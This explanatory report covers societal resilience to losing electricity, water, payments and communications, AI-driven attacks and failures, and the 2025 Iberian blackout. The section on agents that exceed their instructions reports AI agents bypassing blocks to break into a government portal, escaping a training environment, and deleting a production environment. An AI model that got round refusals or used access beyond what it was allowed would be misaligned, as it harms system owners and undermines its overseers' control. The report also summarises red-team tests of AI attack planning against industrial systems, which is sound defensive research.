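# Societal resilience to the sudden loss of trusted digital infrastructure from AI failures

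## How essential services depend on computers and on each other

Societal resilience is the ability of a community to keep essential services going at a reduced level during a failure and to restore them afterwards. The services that matter most in the first days are electricity, water, telephones, payments and medical care. Computers run all of them, and each service needs some of the others. A water company needs electricity for its pumps, a power company needs radio and telephone links to its substations, and a hospital needs nearly all the other services. Attackers could use artificial intelligence (AI) to disable or corrupt these computers, or an AI system could do so by failing. Most of what engineers and emergency planners know about coping with such a loss comes from storms, blackouts, faulty software and attacks that did not involve AI.

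Telephone networks, data centres and payment systems all depend on electricity. *When digital systems fail* (2026) calls power grids the "foundational layer" of digital infrastructure. This report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, sets out the views of experts it convened with the UN's disaster-risk office and Sciences Po in Paris.

Electricity supply in turn depends on communications networks. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example. A fault interrupts the microwave radio network that a power company uses to monitor and control its grid. Without monitoring or control, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. Supply and demand fall out of balance, and the failure spreads into a blackout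 over a large area, which then affects water treatment, sewage collection, refineries and pipelines. The water company had no reason to monitor the radio network where the failure began.

*Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024) simulated 700 historic floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. In the simulations, failures that spread from one system to another caused 64 to 89 percent of service disruptions, and in nearly three out of four events they reached people outside the area hit by the flood or storm. ITU quotes the 89 percent figure as a share of "digital disruptions" and attributes it to observed outages, but it comes from the model and covers healthcare, transport and power as well as communications. The study supports the general point that indirect losses can exceed direct ones, but it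 gives no figure for cyberattacks or AI failures.

### What the computers do

An industrial controller is a small computer that opens valves, runs pumps or switches breakers. The common type is the programmable logic controller, or PLC. It works in a loop, comparing a sensor's reading with a target and using a motor or valve to act on the difference. For example, a water tower's controller starts the pump when the level drops below a set mark and stops it when the tower is full, so nobody needs to be there.

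Remote monitoring, which engineers call SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), connects many such sites to one control room. A central computer collects readings from each site at fixed intervals (every five seconds or every minute in NIST's examples), shows them on a screen and sends back new targets. Railways use SCADA to stop a train before it enters a flooded stretch of track. If the link breaks, a controller at the site can often keep following its last instructions, so the pump may still run, but the control room staff can no longer see or change what it does.

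Cloud services are computers that an organisation rents in someone else's data centre and reaches over a network. A shop's card terminal, for example, uses them when it sends a purchase to a distant server for approval. Renting is cheap, and the large providers cope well with small faults, but it puts many customers' systems in the same buildings. ITU cites the 2021 fire at the French provider OVHcloud's Strasbourg site, which disrupted about 3.6 million websites.

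A digital certificate is a small file that helps a computer confirm who it is communicating with. It ties a name, such as a bank's web address, to a secret key that only the bank should hold. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have agreed to trust, checks the applicant and signs the file. When a customer opens the bank's page, the browser checks the signature and tests whether the site holds the matching key. If either test fails, the customer gets a warning. Software makers use the same method so that a phone can tell a genuine update from a forged one. Both uses depend on the authority signing certificates only for the right applicants. If someone else obtains a certificate in the bank's name, they can set up a fake page that passes both tests, and the customer gets no warning.

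### Stopped systems and false ones

A loss of availability means that a system visibly stops working, as when the card terminal shows an error or the lights go out. A loss of integrity means that the system still runs, but its data, commands or identities may be false. Examples are the forged bank page and a display that shows a full water tower while the tower drains.

Some cyberattacks hide their effects from the people operating the equipment. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning that the FBI and six other US agencies issued in April and updated on July 22, describes attackers who changed what operators saw on their screens. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the controller kept doing its ordinary job after the attackers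 had overridden the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. ITU's experts write that cyber incidents "usually announce themselves", unlike a distant cable break or an overheated data centre. That is true of ransomware, where the attacker wants to be noticed, but not of these attacks.

Such a loss is hard to notice because the usual signs of trouble come from the same system that is now giving false readings. Staff can catch it only by comparing the screen with an independent source, such as a mechanical gauge on the pipe, a laboratory test of a water sample, or a worker's inspection of the tower. Many operators have fewer of these checks than they used to because remote monitoring is meant to reduce site visits.

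A loss of integrity is also hard to end. Engineers who repair a stopped pump can see that the water is flowing again, but after a loss of integrity, the fact that a system is running is little evidence that it has been fixed. Engineers must find out when the falsification began, which backup copies are older than that, and which decisions people made using bad data in the meantime. Often the only convincing remedy is to rebuild the computers from copies known to be untouched, which takes preparation. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, tells owners to check the built-in software of their controllers against a "backup gold copy". This helps only owners who have already made such a copy and protected it from tampering.

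An operator who no longer trusts a running system may have to switch it off, deliberately turning a loss of integrity into a loss of availability. Whether the outage is tolerable depends on what else can provide the service.

### Buffers, fallbacks and shared weak points

An essential service can keep running after a system it depends on fails if it has a buffer or a fallback. A buffer is a stock that the service can draw on when its supply stops, such as a battery, a fuel tank or a water tower. A fallback is another way to deliver the service without the failed system, such as manual valves, paper records or cash. A buffer usually works at once and at full quality until it runs out. A fallback is slower and serves fewer people, but it can last for weeks if staff can sustain the work.

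NIST recommends designing systems to fall back in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more of the work, and then to manual operation with no automation. ITU's experts doubt that many organisations could make the last step. In their view, analogue skills and equipment have disappeared or gone untested, and hospital staff who have only ever used electronic records would struggle to find a patient's information without them. This is expert judgement illustrated with invented scenarios, not a measurement. The experts name pilots as one profession that has acted on the problem, through special training programmes that preserve the skill of flying without satellite navigation.

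Buffers and fallbacks don't help much if all organisations rely on the same thing for theirs. In a common-mode failure, many separate organisations fail at once because they share a component or supplier. The websites in Strasbourg had unrelated owners but relied on the same building. Duplication inside one organisation has the same weakness, because two identical controllers have identical flaws. NIST cautions that redundancy, which protects well against random breakdowns, may not be enough against a malicious attack.

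*Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities*, published in 2016 by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, analysed surveys of 3,174 American facilities from 2011 to 2014. In 30 of the 49 groups of facilities it examined, every facility depended on outside power. Across all groups, 80 percent of the facilities that depended on outside power had some protection against losing it, and all the surveyed hospitals and banks had a backup. The data are old and the owners took part voluntarily, so actual protection may well be worse. Having a generator also doesn't guarantee that a facility can run it for long.

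### The endurance rule

How long a service lasts without a fallback follows from simple arithmetic. For each input that the service cannot do without, take the time at which the input fails and add the buffer for that input. The service fails at the earliest of the results:

*T* = min (*tᵢ* + *bᵢ*)

Here *tᵢ* is the hour at which input *i* fails, and *bᵢ* is how many hours its buffer lasts. Suppose the grid goes down at hour 0 and stays down. Restoring a grid after a total shutdown can take a while, since engineers need a black start, a restart using plants that require no outside electricity. The numbers below are illustrative.

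| Service | Input lost at hour 0 | Buffer | Hour at which the service fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone mast | Grid electricity | 4 hours of battery | 4 |
| Town water | Grid electricity for the pumps | 24 hours of supply in the tower | 24 |
| Hospital | Grid electricity | 72 hours of generator fuel | 72 |

The last row overstates how long the hospital can run, because a hospital also needs water. The town's water fails at hour 24, and if the hospital has no tank of its own, its water buffer is zero. The rule then gives the earlier of 0 + 72 and 24 + 0, so the hospital fails at hour 24 with two days of fuel unused. With a three-day water tank, the second sum becomes 24 + 72 = 96, so fuel is again the limit and the hospital fails at hour 72.

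A lorry can refill the hospital's fuel tank, but someone has to order the delivery. Suppose that staff reorder when the tank is half empty, at hour 36, that delivery takes a day, and that the call has to go through the mast in the table. With a working telephone, the fuel arrives at hour 60, twelve hours before the tank would run dry, and the hospital can continue for as long as deliveries do. But the mast's battery runs out at hour 4, so nobody can place the order at hour 36, and the generator stops at hour 72. To avoid this, staff would have to call within the first four hours, when the tank is still at least 94 percent full and they are probably not thinking about fuel.

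A fallback for the telephone removes the problem, which a bigger tank would only postpone. The fallback can be as cheap as a standing order for the supplier to send a lorry after any long power cut without waiting for a call.

A facility that has arranged for refuelling may still not get enough fuel, or any at all. Petit and Phillips, of Argonne, observe in *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies* that emergency plans within a region tend to look alike. Each typically relies on a backup generator that can run for three or four days without refuelling, and on an agreement that gives the facility priority for fuel deliveries. These agreements give no advantage if every facility has one. Petit and Phillips argue that planners should compare the plans and check whether the region holds enough fuel for all of them. The danger is a slow common-mode failure, in which sites with nothing else in common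 run low on fuel in the same few days and call the same depots.

Argonne's survey found that backup generation lasts much longer, with regional averages from 141 hours in the West to 464 in the Northeast. Generators that burn natural gas have the longest durations in the data and raise those averages. They typically draw on a pipeline instead of a tank, so they last that long only while the gas keeps flowing. In the rule's terms, the owner has replaced a known *b* with an unknown *t*.

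The rule also treats a service as either working or failed, but in an example from Petit and Phillips, a generator may keep a plant running at half its output. They recommend recording, for each resource, how soon a severe impact follows once the supply stops and what share of operations can continue with and without backup. They also point out a limit that is legal rather than physical. Some fire codes require people to leave a building when its water supply fails, even if it still has power. Finally, the rule assumes that people know when the supply stopped. If a false display shows the tower as full, the town may have used up most of its 24 hours before anyone notices.

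### Measuring resilience

The endurance rule gives the moment of failure. It does not cover how bad the failure is or how long recovery takes. The standard measure for that comes from earthquake engineering, from Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A framework to quantitatively assess and enhance the seismic resilience of communities*, which other researchers have cited more than 3,400 times. Draw the level of service over time as a percentage of normal. The loss is the area between the normal line and the actual one:

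*R* = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

*Q*(*t*) is the level of service at time *t*, and the sum runs from the start of the disruption to full recovery. A smaller *R* is better. If time is measured in days, *R* is in percent-days.

If a town's water supply stops completely for two days and then returns in full, the loss is 100 × 2 = 200 percent-days. If a damaged treatment plant delivers 80 percent of the normal supply to a second town for ten days, the loss is 20 × 10, also 200. A supply that drops to zero and recovers steadily over four days loses 200 as well, because the loss plotted over time is a triangle with an area of half of 100 × 4. A long partial failure can therefore cause as great a loss as a short total one, though it will get far less attention.

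Buffers can also be measured in percent-days. A full water tower with one day's supply holds 100 percent-days. It halves the loss in both towns, by covering one of the two dry days in the first and making up the missing fifth of the supply for five of the ten days in the second.

Equal areas do not always mean equal harm. Households with 80 percent of their usual water supply can skip the laundry, but households with none have nothing to drink, and a hospital without water may have to close. An average of 80 percent can also mean either that every tap in a town runs weakly or that a fifth of its homes have no water. Assessments therefore need to consider the depth and distribution of the loss as well as the total.

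The measure also depends on an accurate *Q*(*t*). A loss of availability is easy to measure because the shortfall is visible. But during a loss of integrity, the operator's readings may stay at 100 percent while the water is unsafe to drink, and the curve will show no loss until somebody tests the tap water.

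## How AI could disable or corrupt these systems

AI can make a system visibly stop or keep running on false data. There are four ways this could happen. People can use AI to attack the system. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task with little supervision, can go beyond what its owner asked. An operator can let AI change settings or software, and the AI can get a change wrong. Finally, a service that depends on an AI supplier can fail when the supplier's computers go down. There is far more evidence about attacks than about the other three.

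### People using AI to attack

To damage a plant through its computers, an attacker has to get into the network, find the controllers, work out what they do to the pumps and valves, and make a change that the safety equipment does not stop. Many attackers can get in, but few understand the machinery. The security company Kaspersky listed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), those few attacks differed in whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. One attacker with that knowledge destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

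AI can supply some of the knowledge that attackers lack. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, a Google threat analyst, who argues that obscurity used to partly protect industrial systems, because so few people knew how they worked. In Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), security specialists similarly say that the weaknesses are old, but that attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals to exploit them.

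Frenos, a company that sells industrial cybersecurity, tested how well AI models can plan attacks on power and water systems. It gave 10 models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the results of 2,520 attempts at complete plans. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models succeeded 17.9 to 31.9 percent of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2 percent of the time and the best American one 5.2 percent.

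These figures measure planning, not attacks on live plants. A real attacker would also have to collect the information Frenos supplied and carry out the plan without being caught. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, and it has a commercial interest in the threat. However, its researchers used a fairly simple setup, and one of its founders said better tools might have raised the scores. The open-weight result may matter most in the long run, because no company can suspend the account of someone who runs a model on their own computers.

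In other tests, models attacked practice networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One network imitated a company's office computers and required 32 steps, and the other imitated an industrial control system and required seven. Each tenfold increase in the computing power that models used during an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. The industrial network was much harder, and even the newest models completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average.

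By October, however, AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models found other ways forward when something blocked them. In one case they got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The two sets of tests used different networks and models, so they don't show how fast AI models are improving, but it would still be unwise to rely on the institute's low industrial scores now.

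An attacker's AI can also do damage by mistake. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and it permanently disabled the test controller. An attacker who wanted to control the device undetected would have failed. But the result could be worse for a water company than a successful break-in, because staff can reload a working controller's software but have to find a replacement for a permanently disabled one.

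### Attacks outside the laboratory

In 2025, Anthropic described a spying operation against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies that it believed was the first documented large cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. By late 2026, governments were reporting such attacks themselves. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then published a guide to defending against ready-made AI attack tools. Incidents had already affected federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure organisations, as Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking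 frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) notes.

The clearest official link between AI and industrial controllers is the August warning about Siemens equipment from the NSA and its partners. Unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies called this "an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They described reconnaissance and the development of attack tools, which come before disruption.

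Press accounts can easily overstate what happened in an AI attack, as they did with a July 2026 campaign in which attackers used AI agents against the government of Taiwan. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered about 1,400 files from the attackers. The agents worked in 12 waves over roughly four days, with up to eight running at once on separate targets or techniques. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

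Dream's own report, quoted by CyberScoop, says the agents were "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, referring to energy companies. Several other reports said the attackers had got into these companies. SecurityBrief Asia, for example, wrote that the operation "moved into" at least seven of them. Scanning gives the companies a reason to check their security, but it does not show that anyone got into their systems, let alone near the controls of a power station.

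Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on August 13 without blaming a particular state. Dream places the attack in early July, while the ministry says it began on July 20. How independently the agents acted is also disputed. In Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies*, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep points out that a person still chose the target and set the objective.

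### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can break into a system even when nobody has asked it to attack anything. During an ordinary task, the agent meets an obstacle, such as a refused request, and tries other methods until one works. If its access isn't limited, the method that works may involve breaking into a system.

In June 2026, an AI agent read public and non-public files on an Australian government website and wrote files to its server. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent, an internal model, to find out about public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese said the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

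The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The delay in reporting the breach is more worrying. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents released to parliament. The breach took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email the agency until September 10. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent.

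For nearly twelve weeks the agency did not know that an outsider had written to its server, and it found out only because the outsider admitted it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". The agent also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

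OpenAI disclosed that its models escaped their training environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to complete a security test. CBINEWS reports that the agents had spent months asking one another for help on message boards they had set up for that purpose. In September, researchers linked more attacks to the company's agents, according to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026).

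None of these cases cut off an essential service, and a statistics website is very different from a water plant. But an agent could cause harm without intending to. Industrial equipment can malfunction when it receives unexpected network traffic, so an agent that was only looking for data might stop a controller by probing it.

### Wrong changes by AI that operators install

Utilities and their suppliers also give AI access on purpose. They use it to forecast demand, schedule maintenance and write software, and some let it act on its own conclusions. The AI can cause problems if it misreads a sensor or an instruction and its change takes effect before anybody checks it. If the same software manages many sites, the error reaches all of them.

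An AI system can make a harmful change that looks reasonable. Suppose a water company lets an AI system schedule its pumps to save on electricity. Because the system learned from ordinary summers, it underestimates evening demand in a severe heatwave and lets the water towers run low. No equipment has failed, and control room staff see the pumps running on schedule. Engineers call this model drift, in which an AI's decisions get worse as conditions move away from the data it learned from. Rob Demain, head of the security company e2e-assure, warns in CybersecAsia that drift could lead to unsafe decisions if AI recommendations override established manual checks.

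The cause of the best-known outage that journalists have blamed on an AI agent is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud business had been down for 13 hours the previous December. According to its sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and the tool had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, not AI error, saying that an engineer had misconfigured access permissions and that any other developer tool could have caused the same problem. It added that the outage affected only a service that shows customers their spending, in one region of mainland China.

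Amazon is probably right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But broad permissions are a general danger with these tools, because people grant permissions assuming that whoever holds them will think before deleting something, and an agent may not.

In a February 2026 press release, the consultancy Gartner forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner did not publish a full method, and CybersecAsia observes that security vendors can easily amplify a prediction like this. The mechanism is plausible, but the date has little support, so the forecast is not a reliable estimate of risk.

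### Dependence on an AI service that goes down

Most organisations rent AI from a handful of companies and reach it over the internet, as they do other cloud services. A utility might first use an AI service to sort alarms or help its engineers write software. If it works well, the utility hires fewer people for the job and the remaining staff stop practising the old method. When the service then goes down, the utility no longer has enough practised staff to do the work without it.

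Unless a utility keeps a model on its own computers, its AI service has a buffer of zero under the endurance rule, because the task stops as soon as the connection is lost. The delay is harmless if the AI was writing reports, but harmful if it was sorting alarms during a storm. The risk is also common-mode, meaning one failure could affect many utilities at once, because utilities with different contractors may all depend on the same model.

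AI services sometimes go down, as on June 10, 2025, when many users of OpenAI's ChatGPT got error messages for hours. The evidence that such an outage could interrupt electricity or water supplies is indirect and comes mainly from failures of other shared software. A supplier might also withdraw a model deliberately after discovering that it was behaving dangerously, which has no close equivalent in ordinary cloud outages. Engineers can often estimate how long repairing a data centre will take, but they may have no idea when a withdrawn model will be safe to switch back on.

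### No long outage yet, and the case for defence

As of early December 2026, no public investigation has traced a long loss of power or water to AI. Some recent attacks could be mistaken for such cases. Sabin cites a newspaper report that Iranian-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in the summer, but the shutdown did not affect the wider electricity supply, and nobody has shown that AI played a part. The July attacks on American water systems involved a type of controller that the AI-generated scripts also target, but this does not establish that the attackers used those scripts.

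One reason for the short record may be that AI helps defenders too. A manufacturer can use the same abilities that would help an attacker to find a weakness in its controller first. Anthropic made this argument when it reported the 2025 spying operation, which its staff had used Claude to investigate. Defenders also have the advantage of owning the plant's plans and being able to test openly, and one fix from a manufacturer can protect thousands of customers. A utility could even run a planning exercise like Frenos's against its own network and fix the weaknesses that the successful attack plans shared. CISA's advice suggests that the fixes would often be routine, because the AI attack tools mostly look for known flaws and weak settings.

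The hard part is applying the corrections. Office software updates overnight, but a water company may have to take a pump out of service to update its controller, and many water companies lack the staff and money to do this. Testing can also interrupt the service it is supposed to protect. In August CBINEWS quoted Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that AI agents able to defend networks on their own might be more than a year away, and that attackers would have equivalent agents first because they do not mind breaking things. AI may well favour defenders once owners have replaced or isolated their old equipment. Until then, small utilities with exposed controllers are likely to be worse off.

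### What would set an AI-driven loss apart

Emergency plans mostly assume that a failure will affect one region and then stop, so crews can make repairs without interference. A failure caused by AI could affect more sites, happen faster, involve an attacker that disrupts repairs, and leave fewer systems that people can trust afterwards. Skilled human attackers can produce all of these effects, but they need many people to do it at a large scale.

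AI agents could let an attacker hit many sites at once. An attacker who relies on a limited number of experts has to choose targets, but one who uses AI agents can make more copies of them, limited mainly by the cost of computing. Utilities cope with trouble by borrowing crews from unaffected neighbours, so simultaneous attacks could leave them without that help.

Suppose a region has five teams that can rebuild a water company's controllers, and each rebuild takes two days. If 10 companies lose their controllers, the teams finish on day 4, and the companies' combined downtime is 30 days. If 100 companies lose theirs, the teams finish on day 40, and the combined downtime is 2,100 days. Downtime grows seventyfold when the number of companies grows tenfold because most of the 100 companies spend most of their downtime waiting for a team.

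**Speed.** Most organisations would need longer than the 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory to get the right people on a call. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in that time. A warning from the first victim may therefore come too late for the others. Protection that has to work within minutes must already be in place, such as a mechanical limit on a valve or a connection that staff have unplugged.

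**Adaptation during repair.** Unlike a storm, an attacker can break systems again while crews are repairing them. The attackers in Taiwan had set up their agents to "adapt mid-operation without human intervention" (Dream, quoted by CyberScoop). The agents also searched published security research for techniques that suited the systems they had found. If an attacker still had access during repairs, half of the rebuilt sites might fail again each time. The five teams would then need an average of two rebuilds per site, and the 100 companies would wait about 80 days instead of 40. It may be faster overall to keep sites disconnected until engineers have found out how the attacker got in, though this means explaining to customers why a system that seems to work is still switched off.

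AI could make it harder for operators to tell which systems are still safe to use. In 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the operators halted the pipeline as a precaution while they worked out how far the attack might spread. Three months after the Medicare breach, investigators had to check which other government systems the agent had affected. AI is also finding weaknesses in the cryptography behind digital signatures, which engineers use to tell genuine software from forgeries. And if a utility suspects an AI model that it uses in its work, staff can't safely ask that model to check the damage. They would have to review its past changes by other means.

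## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a day without electricity

At 12:33 on Monday, April 28, 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years, and it involved no attacker and no AI. Nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. The recovery was close to a best case for a total shutdown because the weather was mild, most equipment was intact, the neighboring French grid was working, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers.

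The official European investigation took almost a year. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that several weaknesses combined to cause the collapse.

### Ninety seconds

The cause was excessive voltage, which no European blackout had involved before. Voltage in a grid is a little like pressure in a water pipe, and equipment disconnects automatically when it gets too high. Voltage rises when there is a surplus of reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and many power plants absorb it.

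Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing across the Spanish and Portuguese grids. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting some internal lines, but the lines then carried less power, so the voltage rose. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected.

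Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. The transformer's protection system had reacted to the voltage on the other side. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW of generation disconnected in Badajoz, and another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces within about two seconds.

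*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes how each plant that dropped out stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the plants around it until they dropped out too. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV, but power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the safety margin was at most 5 kV. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

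The grid's automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. When generation is short, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz, and the defences cut off customers in stages. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry found that the frequency passed the sixth and final threshold for these cuts, 48 Hz, at 12:33:22. But the underlying problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

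The Spanish organisations still disagree about who was to blame. In *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), the grid operator Red Eléctrica maintains that it did not fail and blames power plants that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The government committee agreed about the plants, but also found that Red Eléctrica had not replaced a plant that was scheduled to control voltage and had dropped out the evening before. ENTSO-E's panel left liability to national authorities. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations showed that having more heavy spinning generators to steady the grid would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe, although a shortage of them was a popular explanation for the blackout.

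Many people suspected a cyberattack. Safe Communities Portugal's *Portugal Safety and Security Report Wednesday 30th April 2025* (2025) mentions social media users who blamed Russia, and a Spanish court opened a case. Red Eléctrica ruled out an attack the next day, but the government committee did not report until mid-June that it had found no sign of one. Its investigators searched up to a week of records from before the collapse. They found that some companies had no central store for these records and that some had not properly separated their office computers from their control systems.

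That delay would have mattered far more if AI or a human attacker had caused the collapse, because engineers restored the grid in less than a day using computers that nobody had had time to check.

### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power plants need electricity to run the pumps, fans and controls they use to start. A black start therefore has to begin with the few plants that can start on their own, or with electricity from a neighbouring grid. The Spanish plan used hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco.

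Operators first clear the network by opening switches, so that a newly started plant will not have to supply a whole region at once. They need to know which switches are open. If a screen shows a closed switch as open, they may connect the plant to a town they did not mean to supply yet. Red Eléctrica counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations over the whole recovery.

**Starting a plant and building an island.** A hydroelectric plant with its own battery or diesel generator can open its water gates and begin to turn. Engineers then connect a line and a small number of customers, forming an isolated working area that they call an island. In an island, supply must match demand almost exactly. If demand is higher than supply by Δ*P*, and nothing corrects it, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

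d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

where *f*₀ is the normal 50 Hz, *S* is the combined rating of the generators, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. Take an island with 200 MW of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds. If engineers connect a district that draws 20 MW more than they expected, the frequency falls by 0.6 Hz per second and reaches 48 Hz in about three seconds unless the plant responds. In a grid with 25,000 MW of generators, the same mistake lowers the frequency by only 0.005 Hz per second.

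Engineers therefore connect customers in small blocks and wait for the frequency to settle after each one. They need an accurate frequency reading and a good estimate of how much power each district will draw. In Spain, rooftop solar panels made many of these estimates wrong, because panels that operators could not see or control came back on with their districts. According to Power Magazine, attempts to start islands failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and engineers had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. The government committee found that several plants with a legal duty to start alone could not do so stably.

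**Help from neighbours.** Restarting a grid is much easier with a line from a working grid than with a lone plant, because thousands of generators hold the working grid's frequency steady. France was sending electricity to the Basque Country 11 minutes after the collapse, and it eventually supplied up to 2,000 MW. Morocco supplied as much as 900 MW, according to calculations from public data in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). Portugal's grid was connected only to Spain's, so Portugal had to rely on a gas plant near Porto and a hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode. The first attempts to start both plants failed, and neither was running until 16:11, more than three and a half hours into the blackout (ENTSO-E, 2025).

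**Joining the islands.** Two islands can join only when their voltage and frequency match and their currents rise and fall together. Otherwise, closing the switch between them sends a surge through both, which can shut them down again. Engineers compare measurements from the two sides and agree when to close the switch, often by telephone. Once the islands are large enough, engineers can start ordinary gas plants and connect more customers. In Spain, 13 gas and other thermal units were running by 21:20, and 31 by about 03:00.

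The main steps were as follows, in Spanish time:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | Electricity arrives from France |
| 13:07 | First Spanish customers reconnected, around Irún (31 MW) |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside electricity for their own equipment |
| 16:11 | First Portuguese plant starts alone |
| 17:49 | Engineers join the Duero and Basque islands |
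| 18:36 | Spain sends electricity to Portugal |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand back |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid restored |
| 04:00 | All Spanish transmission substations live |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand back |

If supply rose steadily from the collapse to the halfway point, and from there to seven in the morning, Spain lost about 40 percent of a day's electricity, equivalent to a complete outage of just under ten hours. Some people waited only minutes for power to return, while others waited about 16 hours. Nuclear plants got power back early because they must cool their fuel even when shut down, and they had been relying on emergency generators to do so. In Portugal, the grid operator REN planned to supply hospitals, security forces, airports and transport first, once it could reach them, according to its *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects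 Portugal* (2025).

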